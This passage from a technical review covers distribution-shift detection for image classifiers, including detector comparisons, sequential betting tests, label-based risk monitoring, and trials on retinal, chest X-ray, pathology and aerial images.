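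The table shows results for the five image shifts, with batches of 128 images and thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate. CelebA is the only harmless shift, so its figure is how often the detector correctly raised no alarm. TabPFN and TabICL are PFNs. Waterbirds contains images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Detector | CelebA, silent | Camelyon17, alarm | Waterbirds, alarm | CIFAR-10.1, alarm | PACS, alarm |
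|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63% | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Energy | 4% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Classifier outputs (BBSD) | 64% | 94% | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| MMD | 54% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 27% | 19% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| CALD with TabICL | 97% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

CALD with TabICL was nearly perfect on all five, but with TabPFN it did worse than MSP on three of them. The researchers suspect that the part of TabPFN that CALD retrains is too small. They also chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using examples known to be shifted, which an operator would not have, but they report that a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

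One harmless image shift, CelebA, is too few to support a conclusion about images, and it is a borderline case. The model's accuracy on it fell by 4.5 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold for harm at 4.8 points, based on the statistical uncertainty in measuring the drop. For a hospital that can tolerate a loss of only two points, CelebA would be a harmful shift, and failing to detect it would be an error.

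The other harmless shifts are in one text dataset and five tabular datasets. MMD raised an alarm on every batch from all five tabular datasets, including a census dataset on which accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. CALD never raised an alarm on the census dataset, but with either PFN it raised one on at least 92% of batches from a hospital readmission dataset and a bank marketing dataset, both harmless by the same cut-off. The comparison does not include Detectron and D3M, which perturb a classifier trained for a single task.

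The paper gives a general reason why such errors are hard to avoid. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If each input has one fixed label, the loss of accuracy is

p_test(M) − p_ref(M)

that is, the increase in the share of inputs that fall in M. Movement anywhere else makes no difference to accuracy. If 30% of the images change from one kind that the classifier always gets right to another such kind, the loss is zero. If they change to a kind that it always gets wrong, the loss is 30 points. The change in the images may be equally large in both cases, and a detector that measures change in the features will respond to both. On COIL-100, the new angles moved the images a long way without moving more of them into M. Finding M takes labels, and labels from the reference set can reveal it only where reference images exist.

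A stronger shift signal often accompanies greater harm but does not prove it. In an experiment with artificial data, Nguyen and colleagues moved points along the boundary between two classes, which makes no point harder to classify. CALD hardly responded to a small move but raised alarms at larger, equally harmless ones. With photographs from Waterbirds, however, detection became more reliable as they raised the share of birds on misleading backgrounds and accuracy fell.

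### Rare conditions that were always poorly covered

A shift test cannot detect a bias that the training and deployment images share, or a classifier's weakness in conditions that were always rare. If fog, snow and low sun are as rare in deployment as they were in training, the test should report no shift, but the classifier may still fail on all three.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a way to measure this risk before deployment. The operator first divides the situations that the system will meet into distinct conditions, such as combinations of weather, time of day and camera position. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all conditions with fewer than τ examples in the data:

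B(τ) = Σ P(s) over conditions s with fewer than τ examples

For τ = 1, this is the probability that the next image shows a condition absent from the data. Good-Turing estimation, a method I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates it as the fraction of images whose condition occurs exactly once. If 80 of 1,000 images each show a condition that no other image shows, the estimate is 80/1,000, or 8%. The reasoning is that if one-off conditions are common in the data, more new ones are probably still to come.

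Overall accuracy is a weighted average, as with sunny and cloudy images. If 8% of images come from uncovered conditions (B = 8%), and the model is 98% accurate on covered conditions and 60% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%. A random validation set will give roughly the right overall accuracy, but it will contain too few examples of any single rare condition to show which ones the model handles badly.

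Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities and on records of 275 hospital admissions, not on images. In both datasets, about 95% of the probability lay in conditions with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the conditions. Sorting 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis codes was bound to leave most codes with very few patients, and if every photograph counted as its own condition, blind-spot mass would be 100%.

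A model also doesn't necessarily fail under conditions with few examples, as the digits at untrained angles showed. To apply the measure to images, an operator would need a list of conditions that plausibly affect accuracy and a record of which ones each image shows. The result would indicate where to collect more labelled images, which comparing two equally sparse sets cannot do.

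## Monitoring continuously without constant false alarms

A significance level limits the chance of a false alarm in a single test, but an operator monitoring a deployed classifier repeats the test for as long as the classifier is in use. If the operator runs an independent test each day at the 5% level and the data never shift, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the operator should expect about 18 false alarms.

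A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would lower the daily significance level to 0.17%, but monitoring usually has no end date. One solution is to lower the level every day so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives a schedule that uses the level (6/π²)α/t² on day t. With α = 5%, the level is 3% on the first day, 0.0034% on the thirtieth and about 0.00002% after a year, when the test can detect only very large shifts.

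It is often practical to choose the test level α by deciding how frequent false alarms may be. If daily tests are independent, a false alarm occurs every 1/α days on average, which is every 20 days at 5% and about once a year at 0.27%.

Some common tools don't control the rate at all. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a variable into bins and compares each bin's share of the reference data, p, with its share of the new data, q:

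PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

A common rule raises an alarm when the population stability index exceeds 0.2, whatever the batch size. With ten bins and a batch of 50, the index averages about 0.18 by chance alone. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days without any shift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on 29 days with batches of 100. The data were tabular census records, not images. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the false alarms of other tests, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it.

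Confirming that a false alarm rate is low takes a lot of uneventful footage. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a camera tampering detector that raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. A detector that averages 0.33 false alarms an hour would have a 5% chance of raising none in that time, so the result only rules out rates above about eight a day. The footage also has to include difficult conditions. A simple comparison of image histograms raised no false alarms in 8.6 hours of ordinary video, but about 46 an hour on clips with problems such as camera shake and bad weather.

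### Windows and delay

A monitor usually tests a window of the most recent images. Suppose a camera takes 100 images a day and the share of cloudy ones rises from 5% to 7%. A test that checks each day's images separately and raises an alarm if 10 or more are cloudy detects the change on 16% of days and gives a false alarm every 36 days on average. With separate windows of 1,000 images and an alarm at 64 or more cloudy ones, the test detects the change in 79% of windows and gives a false alarm about once a year, but each window takes ten days to fill. If the share jumps to 20% instead, the daily test is better because it almost always detects the change after one day.

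In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection rates on real aerial photographs also generally rose with window size, though some tests did well even with the smallest window. Computing the result adds further delay. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, cut this computing time by a factor of about 100,000 compared with the best earlier method. They calculate in advance what share of familiar images should pass each of several confidence thresholds, with a margin for chance. Checking a window then only requires counting how many of its images pass each threshold, without using the reference set again.

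Moving the 1,000-image window forward every day would shorten the wait, since a large shift can trigger the alarm before shifted images fill the window. But each test would then share 900 images with the previous one, so the results would be strongly correlated. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that ordinary p-values are then little help in predicting how long the monitor will run before a false alarm. A threshold designed for a single test still limits the false alarm rate, but in their experiments the actual rate was orders of magnitude below that limit. A monitor this conservative misses shifts that it could have detected at the false alarm rate the operator was willing to accept.

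One recommended approach is to set the average time to a false alarm directly. The operator simulates many image streams by sampling from the reference set and runs the monitor on each one. At every step, the operator sets the threshold so that the monitor raises an alarm on the same small fraction of the streams that have not had one yet. The chance of a false alarm is then about the same at every step, provided the real images arrive as independently as the simulated ones.

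### When the images are not independent

Real images often arrive in related groups. A thousand consecutive video frames may show 40 seconds of the same road, and ten scans of one patient show the same lungs.

Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 new scans, ten nearly identical ones from each of 100 patients, against 1,000 reference scans from different patients. In the earlier ten-dimension Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) example, which also had 1,000 images on each side, the gap had to exceed about 0.077 to count as a shift. But the new scans carry only about as much information as 100 independent ones, so in each dimension chance alone will produce a gap that large in about 65% of batches, instead of the intended 0.5%.

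The simplest remedy is to test one scan per patient, or video frames far enough apart to show different scenes. To use all the images, the operator can run a permutation test that shuffles each patient's scans or each clip's frames as a group, in both the reference set and the test set. This keeps related images together, as they are in the real data.

Another option is to set the threshold on past data in their original order, but the detector may then miss real changes. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two streams in their original order. Setting the thresholds on unshuffled data removed these alarms, but also nearly all of the power to detect deliberately added corruption. Dependence between neighbouring items explained only part of the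 problem. The streams were also drifting, and a threshold high enough to prevent alarms from that drift is too high to detect most other changes.

Expected changes can also cause false alarms. If the reference set covers day and night, any batch from a single night differs from it, and an ordinary test will raise an alarm every night. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the operator name a context that may change, such as the time of day. Its test, a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares new night images with the reference set's night images. In the paper's example of classifying animal photographs, a night batch containing only wolves and owls is normal, but an owl in a daytime batch is a sign of a real shift.

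The method assigns each image to the "new" group with a probability that depends on its context, so the simulated batches consist mostly of night images, like the real one. An ordinary permutation test would not work because shuffling would spread the night images evenly over both groups. The reference set must contain some images from every context that occurs in the new batch.

The test ignores any change that the context explains, even a harmful one. If the context is the weather, a larger share of cloudy images causes no alarm, even if the classifier makes far more mistakes on them.

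### Betting against the null hypothesis

A sequential test lets the operator check the data after every image and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate. One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a score of 1 and, at each step, multiplies it by a factor computed from the new data. The factor is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if there is no shift. Statisticians call this factor an e-value, which *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains in terms of betting.

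Suppose a domain classifier sees one image at a time, which is equally likely to be a reference image or a new one. The bettor stakes 20% of the current score on each guess, so a right guess multiplies the score by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. Without a shift, the classifier is right half the time, and the expected factor is

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

Without a shift, the score therefore cannot be expected to grow. If a shift lets the classifier guess right 60% of the time, the score typically grows by about 2% per image and reaches 20 after about 150 images. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) and *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) both develop tests that bet on a classifier in a similar way.

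The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level. Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, guarantees that without a shift the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the score reaches 20. Stopping early cannot raise the expected score above 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected score, and the other cases could not lower it because the score is never negative.

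If a shift multiplies the score by 1.25 each day, a score that starts at 1 reaches 18.2 after 13 days and 22.7 after 14, so the alarm comes on day 14.

The delay can be much longer if the shift comes late. In the example with the domain classifier, one right guess and one wrong guess multiply the score by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the score tends to shrink when there is no shift. After 1,000 images without a shift, it will typically be about one billionth. A shift that starts then will trigger the alarm after about 1,160 images instead of 150.

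The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new bet of 1 at every step and adding up the scores of all the bets. Without a shift, the total grows by at most 1 per step on average, so it takes at least c steps on average to reach a threshold of c. With one step a day and a threshold of 365, the average time to a false alarm is at least a year. This guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality, because a monitor that runs long enough may well raise a false alarm eventually, but the procedure can detect a late shift about as quickly as an early one.

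### A domain classifier that learns as images arrive

Jang and colleagues chose not to use a sequential test. They argue that limiting false alarms over all time would make it impossible to guarantee the detection of a shift that starts late. They instead adapt the classifier two-sample test to a moving window:

1. For each new image, draw a random reference image.
2. Let the current domain classifier guess which set each of the two images came from.
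3. Work out the classifier's accuracy over the window, with an exact 99% confidence interval. Raise an alarm if the interval does not include 50%.
4. Train the classifier on the two images, then move on to the next pair.

Because the classifier guesses before it trains on an image, every image can serve for both testing and training.

The researchers compared their method with others on two image collections, ImageNet and iWildCam, and on Py150, a collection of program code. In one ImageNet trial, the reference images showed 60 dog breeds and the shifted images showed 60 others. This is closer to semantic shift than to covariate shift, because the new breeds were absent from the reference set. When the shift was sudden, their method needed 190 shifted images to reach a detection rate of 80%. An otherwise similar method that set aside every second image for testing needed 720, and a betting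 test needed 660. A deep kernel test needed only 180, but its false alarm rate was about 2%, above the permitted 1%.

Two other trials fit the definition of covariate shift better. When the researchers slightly blurred or distorted ImageNet photographs, added a little noise or changed the contrast, the method needed 180 to 230 images. On iWildCam, where the shifted images were wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it needed 670. The only other method to reach 80% with fewer than 4,000 images was a classical sequential test, which needed 1,410. Doubling the size of the window made detection steadier, but the monitor took longer to detect that a shift had ended.

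The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each check separately. In the trials, a check ran after every ten images. At that rate, a camera that takes 1,000 images a day would produce up to one false alarm a day on average, although the alarms would tend to cluster because the windows overlap.

The limit also assumes that the images are independent, which was true in the trials because the researchers drew them at random. This would not be true of video frames. After training on one frame labelled "new", the classifier could easily recognise the next, nearly identical frame as new, so its accuracy would rise above 50% without any shift.

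### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

A monitor that raises an alarm at every change is of little use where mild changes are common. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, propose a betting score that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only if the adaptation fails. The score is a conformal martingale. "Martingale" means that, without a shift, its expected next value equals its current value, and "conformal" refers to how the method ranks each new example:

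1. Measure how strange the example is, for instance by how little probability the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Compute a p-value, roughly the share of labelled calibration examples that are at least as strange. Without a shift, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the score by a bet on the p-value, such as 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 gives a factor of 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 gives 0.6. The average factor without a shift is 1.

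If the classifier starts to make more mistakes, small p-values become more common and the score grows. The full method bets on both small and large p-values, so it can also detect the opposite change.

WATCH adapts to covariate shift by weighting each calibration example with an estimate of the density ratio. In the weather example, cloudy calibration images would count for more and sunny ones for less. A mistake on a new cloudy image then no longer looks unusual, because mistakes are common among the cloudy calibration images. The score should still grow if the labelling rule changes, or if the new images are so unlike the calibration images that no weighting can match them.

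A second score, which uses only the images, determines when the weighting starts. It also helps explain an alarm. If both scores are high, the likely cause is a severe covariate shift, and if only the main score is high, the cause is probably concept shift. The main score requires the correct label for every example it uses, so WATCH as a whole can't run on unlabelled images.

The main image experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness. With the mildest alteration and more than half of the images in the stream unaltered, an ordinary conformal martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. With a medium alteration and 40% unaltered images, the weighted martingale rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. It crossed the threshold with the strongest alteration and 30% unaltered images. Neither martingale raised an alarm when all the images were unaltered. These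 results are averages of only five runs, and the more extensive experiments, including all measurements of detection delay, used tabular data.

A shift that WATCH can adapt to can still do harm. In the weather example, a correctly weighted score would not raise an alarm, even though the classifier was making several times as many mistakes. WATCH pairs its monitor with a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each image. After a shift, the weighting adjusts the size of these sets so that they still contain the correct label about as often as intended. A user who sees three possible diagnoses has some protection, because the set shows that the model is uncertain. If the system acts only on the most likely label, no one is warned that accuracy has dropped.

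### Monitoring the error rate when some labels arrive

Label-free methods can only estimate or guess at harm, but many systems eventually receive some correct labels, for example when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use such labels to monitor the error rate itself. Their test raises an alarm when

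L > U + ε

where U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment, L is a lower bound on the error rate since deployment, and ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. L is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can update it after every label. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chosen level, even if the data drift continuously. The test makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it can also detect concept shift that leaves the images unchanged.

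Suppose the classifier made 3.4% errors on 1,000 labelled validation images. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, gives an upper bound of U = 7.7% on the true validation error rate at 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of five percentage points, L, the lower bound on the error rate since deployment, has to exceed 12.7%. If the true error rate since deployment is 18.8%, about 500 labels would be required to reach that threshold with the same inequality and a single check. A bound that is valid at all times requires more. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter when the errors vary little.

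The labels can arrive late and cover only some of the images, but the labelled ones have to be representative. If doctors order biopsies only for suspicious lesions, the error rate among the labelled images may differ greatly from the overall rate.

Averaging over the whole time since deployment also makes the test slow to detect a late shift. If the error rate stays at 3.4% for 10,000 labelled images and then rises to 18.8%, the average exceeds 12.7% only after about 15,000 more images. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, much like the repeated bets in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead bets on whether the current error rate exceeds a limit. On three tabular datasets, Prinster and colleagues tested scores that detected concept shift three to five times sooner than Podkopaev and Ramdas's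 basic test.

Unlabelled images can make a small number of labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label the remaining images and use the true labels to correct its bias:

estimated error = error on unlabelled images according to the second model + (true error − error according to the second model) on labelled images

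Suppose the second model's labels imply that the classifier is wrong on 15% of the unlabelled images and 16% of the labelled ones, but the true error rate on the labelled images is 19%. The second model's labels understate the error there by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled images is 15% + 3% = 18%. This correction removes the bias, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is. If the second model is good, the estimate also varies less than one based on the true labels alone, so the lower bound rises sooner. The full method gives the second model's labels less weight when they are less useful.

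The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error rate exceeded the tolerated limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using only the labelled images, at about step 800. The unlabelled images therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the trial. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

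### Using image alarms to decide when to buy labels

If labels are expensive, an operator might pay for only one in every 100. If the error rate rises just after one of these labels, the operator gets no evidence of it for the next 99 images. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that no rule can avoid this kind of wait if it uses only past labels to decide when to buy new ones. Buying a fraction b of the labels adds about 1/b steps to the worst-case delay, on top of the time needed to gather enough evidence.

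Monitoring the images costs nothing, so Cao uses a shift in them as the signal to start buying every label. Only the labels can trigger the final alarm, so a harmless shift in the images cannot count as evidence of harm, but a harmful one still prompts an immediate check.

Cao tested the idea on simulated data and US census records, not images. One model had learned from Californian data to predict income. Its inputs shifted by a similar amount in South Dakota and Washington, DC, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in DC. Across two prediction tasks and three label budgets, the best of three rules based on past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the rule based on inputs to detect harmful shifts. The gap was largest with the smallest budgets.

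The input-based rule performed badly when the labels changed but the inputs did not. In the hardest case, it missed the change in all 500 runs, each 200,000 steps long. A combined rule that also used past labels to decide when to request new ones missed it in 49 runs.

After harmless shifts, the rule requested about 99.8% of the labels in Washington and 99.98% in Alaska, although the label budget was never more than 1%. The budget holds only while the inputs resemble the original data. After a lasting shift, the signal stays on even though the labels keep showing that nothing is wrong. Resetting the signal after checking the labels reduced the number requested on Washington's income data, but Cao did not test this variant on the other task. After a harmless shift like the new viewing angles in COIL-100, the basic rule could require an expert to label almost every new photograph.

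## Trials on medical and aerial images

Some trials study changes that the researchers did not create, such as the arrival of COVID-19 or a hospital's switch to a different scanner. Almost all of these trials replay stored images after the event, so the researchers, unlike an operator, know when the change happened and usually have labels for the whole period.

### Retinal screening

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina from several hospitals in California. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The network caught 66% of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist, but this ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The 50% figure comes from only 261 photographs, few of which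 would have shown the disease.

The researchers used real photographs and created the shifts by restricting the test set to one subgroup of patients, while the reference set contained every kind of patient. The table gives detection rates for a domain classifier and for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a deep kernel, both trained on 1,000 images from each set.

| Test images show only | Domain classifier, 100 images | Domain classifier, 500 images | Deep kernel MMD, 100 images | Deep kernel MMD, 500 images |
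|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 84% | 93% | 35% | 100% |
| The lowest usable image quality | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

The domain classifier did best overall, mainly because it needed fewer test images. With 500 test images, the deep kernel matched it on eye diseases and outperformed it on ethnicity. Memory limits forced the researchers to shrink the kernel's images to 96 by 96 pixels, but a domain classifier on equally small images still detected 98% of the quality shifts. Liu and colleagues had found that the deep kernel did better than the domain classifier on CIFAR-10.1. Koch and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because researchers know how to train classifiers well and have less experience with kernels.

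Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on the grading network's outputs detected a shift to patients with other eye diseases as well as the domain classifier did. They needed only about 50 test images to detect photographs too poor to grade, compared with 200 for the deep kernel, but were weaker on most other shifts. Neither the KS tests nor the deep kernel detected a change to Latin American patients only, whose photographs already made up 69% of the training images. The domain classifier detected this change almost every time, after training on 2,000 images from each of the two distributions. Unlike the KS tests, though, a domain classifier must be trained on perhaps 1,000 new photographs before a clinic can start testing for a shift.

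The change to women only was by far the hardest to detect. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time. Missing this shift would have done little damage, because the network's referral decisions were right for 94% of photographs of women, the same as for all patients. Among patients with other eye diseases, accuracy was lower, at 90%, but the network caught 82% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 66% among all patients. Whether that shift is harmful depends on whether the clinic cares more about overall accuracy or about catching cases that need referral.

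### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. In March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, began to appear often, and fewer patients came in with other complaints. Both changes were obvious to radiologists.

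The researchers compared 500 X-rays from one period of about 30 days with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between the two, and moved both periods forward through time. They represented each image by features from an autoencoder and a classifier's outputs for 14 findings, then ran an MMD test. The test detected the start of the first wave after a delay, and later detected its end. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

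Measured accuracy therefore stayed the same when the images changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the change was harmless. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it would not change if every predicted probability became too high but the ranking stayed the same. An average across findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When the researchers artificially varied the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such software too.

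They also added patients of one kind to otherwise ordinary batches of 4,000 X-rays. The combined test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected extra patients over 65 only at 30% and extra men only at 40%. With 500 images in each set, it did not detect even the largest increase in men they tried. Collecting 4,000 X-rays might take a large provider days and a small one months.

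Checking a sample of cases by hand does not make shift detection unnecessary. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, because 90% of its patients are men. If 83 of the men's alerts and 8 of the women's are correct, the audit gives 91%. Suppose the proportions reverse, so that 90% of patients are women. The true figure drops to

0.10 × 83/90 + 0.90 × 8/10 = 0.81

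or 81%, but the audit still gives 91% until somebody notices that the patients have changed.

### One score from images, records and outputs

A hospital that monitors hundreds of quantities needs some way to combine them. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, built a single score for chest X-rays from three sources: the records stored with each image (such as the patient's age, the view and the scanner settings), features from an autoencoder, and the classifier's outputs. For each quantity, the system measures how far the latest 30 days differ from the reference set, using a KS or chi-squared statistic m, and then computes

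score = Σ w × (m − usual value of m) / (usual spread of m)

Dividing by the usual spread puts all the quantities on the same scale. The weight w is larger for quantities that tracked the classifier's accuracy on validation data. The researchers reverse the sign, so a falling score means the images are becoming less like the reference set.

The researchers replayed the 2014 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. Accuracy hardly changed over that year, so they introduced drift themselves. Adding side views, which the classifier had not been trained on, lowered its AUC from above 0.90 to about 0.85 and the score to about −4. When only side views remained, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. Adding X-rays of children lowered the score far more than the accuracy.

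In another experiment, the researchers replaced the normal stream with images that were hard for the classifier, and the weighted score closely tracked the loss of accuracy. This result is less impressive than it looks because the test closely resembled the conditions for which they had tuned the score. They had added badly classified images to the validation data before calculating the weights on it. Without the weights, the score barely separated mild from severe losses.

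The conference version, *CheXstray* (2023), describes the score as a strong proxy for true performance. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, some of whom had developed the original score, tried a revised version on a natural shift. They replayed all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital carried out between July 2019 and June 2021, using the last three months of 2019 as the reference set. They replaced the autoencoder with a large pretrained encoder, and the test statistics with distances between distributions.

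The score rose rapidly in mid-March 2020, passed the alarm threshold of 10 and never returned to its earlier level. The Canadian test, by contrast, compared each period with a recent one, so it responded to the beginning and the end of the wave. A fixed reference set shows that conditions are still abnormal, but the alarm stays on until somebody chooses a new reference. When the researchers chose a new reference set from the end of 2020, the score returned to its normal range.

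Accuracy became less predictable after the shift, but it did not always fall. The AUC for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, dropped and stayed low, while the AUC for lung opacity improved. The table shows how often the AUC for six of the nine findings stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71% | 5% |
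| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 85% | 81% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% |

Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high score is a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. The evidence for sensitivity comes from a single event, the pandemic. Nearly every window with a high score came after it began, so the two columns mostly compare the months before and after its start. The normal range may also be too narrow, since the AUC for cardiomegaly was outside it 29% of the time even when the score was low.

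The score raised no false alarms in the 234 windows before Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. But successive windows share 29 of their 30 days, and only about 70 of the 234 ended after the training and reference periods. On the same data, ordinary p-values repeatedly crossed the alarm threshold when nothing substantial had changed, as one would expect with large samples.

The cardiomegaly result may have fallen because more X-rays were taken from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. According to the stored records, the share of X-rays using this view rose from less than 20% before the pandemic to more than 40% by mid-2020. The timing does not prove that the view caused the drop, but it gives the hospital a specific cause to investigate, which the image features alone would not have done.

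### Tissue slides from two new hospitals

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (January 2026), Guan and Zhou of Brigham and Women's Hospital compared changes in the images with changes in a model's confidence. They used PathGen-CLIP, which matches microscope images to text and labels each image "tumor" or "normal" tissue, whichever fits better.

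The images came from Camelyon17, the collection on which Detectron detected a harmful shift in small batches. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied the reference set, and two others, each with a different scanner, supplied the new images. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital. Half of the images showed tumours.

They measured the change in the images by several distances, each divided by its usual value for batches from the reference hospitals. For confidence, they used

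C = 2 × average of |p − ½|

where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. C is 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1, and 0 if every prediction is ½.

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| MMD between images | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in confidence, C | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
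| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Images from both hospitals differed greatly from the reference set, but performance collapsed at only one hospital. At the other, performance rose even though the images were farther from the reference set by Mahalanobis distance. Confidence changed in the same direction as performance at both hospitals, so in this trial it was a better warning of performance loss than Mahalanobis distance.

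The 20 batches from each hospital share its scanner and staining, so the trial amounts to two observations, one harmful shift and one harmless one. Guan and Zhou treat any fall in confidence as a possible warning. An unshifted batch would show a slight fall about half the time, so a monitor used in practice would need a threshold. A model can also become more confident while making more mistakes, and two hospitals are too few to show how often that happens.

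A controlled experiment on chest X-rays helps explain why the two kinds of signal disagree. As in the MAGDiff example, changes in a network's features can cancel out when the next layer adds them up. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed the features of two classifiers in this way, so the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. An MMD test raised an alarm in all six trials when run on the features and in none when run on the logits.

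They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. The shift in average output probability was the best predictor of the increase in the probabilities' squared error, while the feature test was the best predictor of losses in AUC. Both classifiers had failed the researchers' minimum standard on this collection before any image was altered, so the experiment shows what the alarms respond to but not how well they would work in a clinic.

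### Aerial photographs

Drones may have to detect a change of scene quickly and with little computing power. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares three free software libraries for this purpose. Alibi-Detect and NannyML test batches of images, while PyTorch-OOD scores images one at a time.

The researchers trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, and tested them on two other collections, AID and UCMerced. For each comparison, they kept only the classes that RESISC45 shared with the test collection, so accuracy on RESISC45 itself differs slightly between the two comparisons.

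| Network | RESISC45, classes shared with AID | AID | RESISC45, classes shared with UCMerced | UCMerced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Every network lost accuracy on the shifted images, and the network that was most accurate on familiar images lost the least. A team that can run a larger network may gain more from it than from adding a shift detector to a smaller one, although a drone may not have enough memory or power for the larger network.

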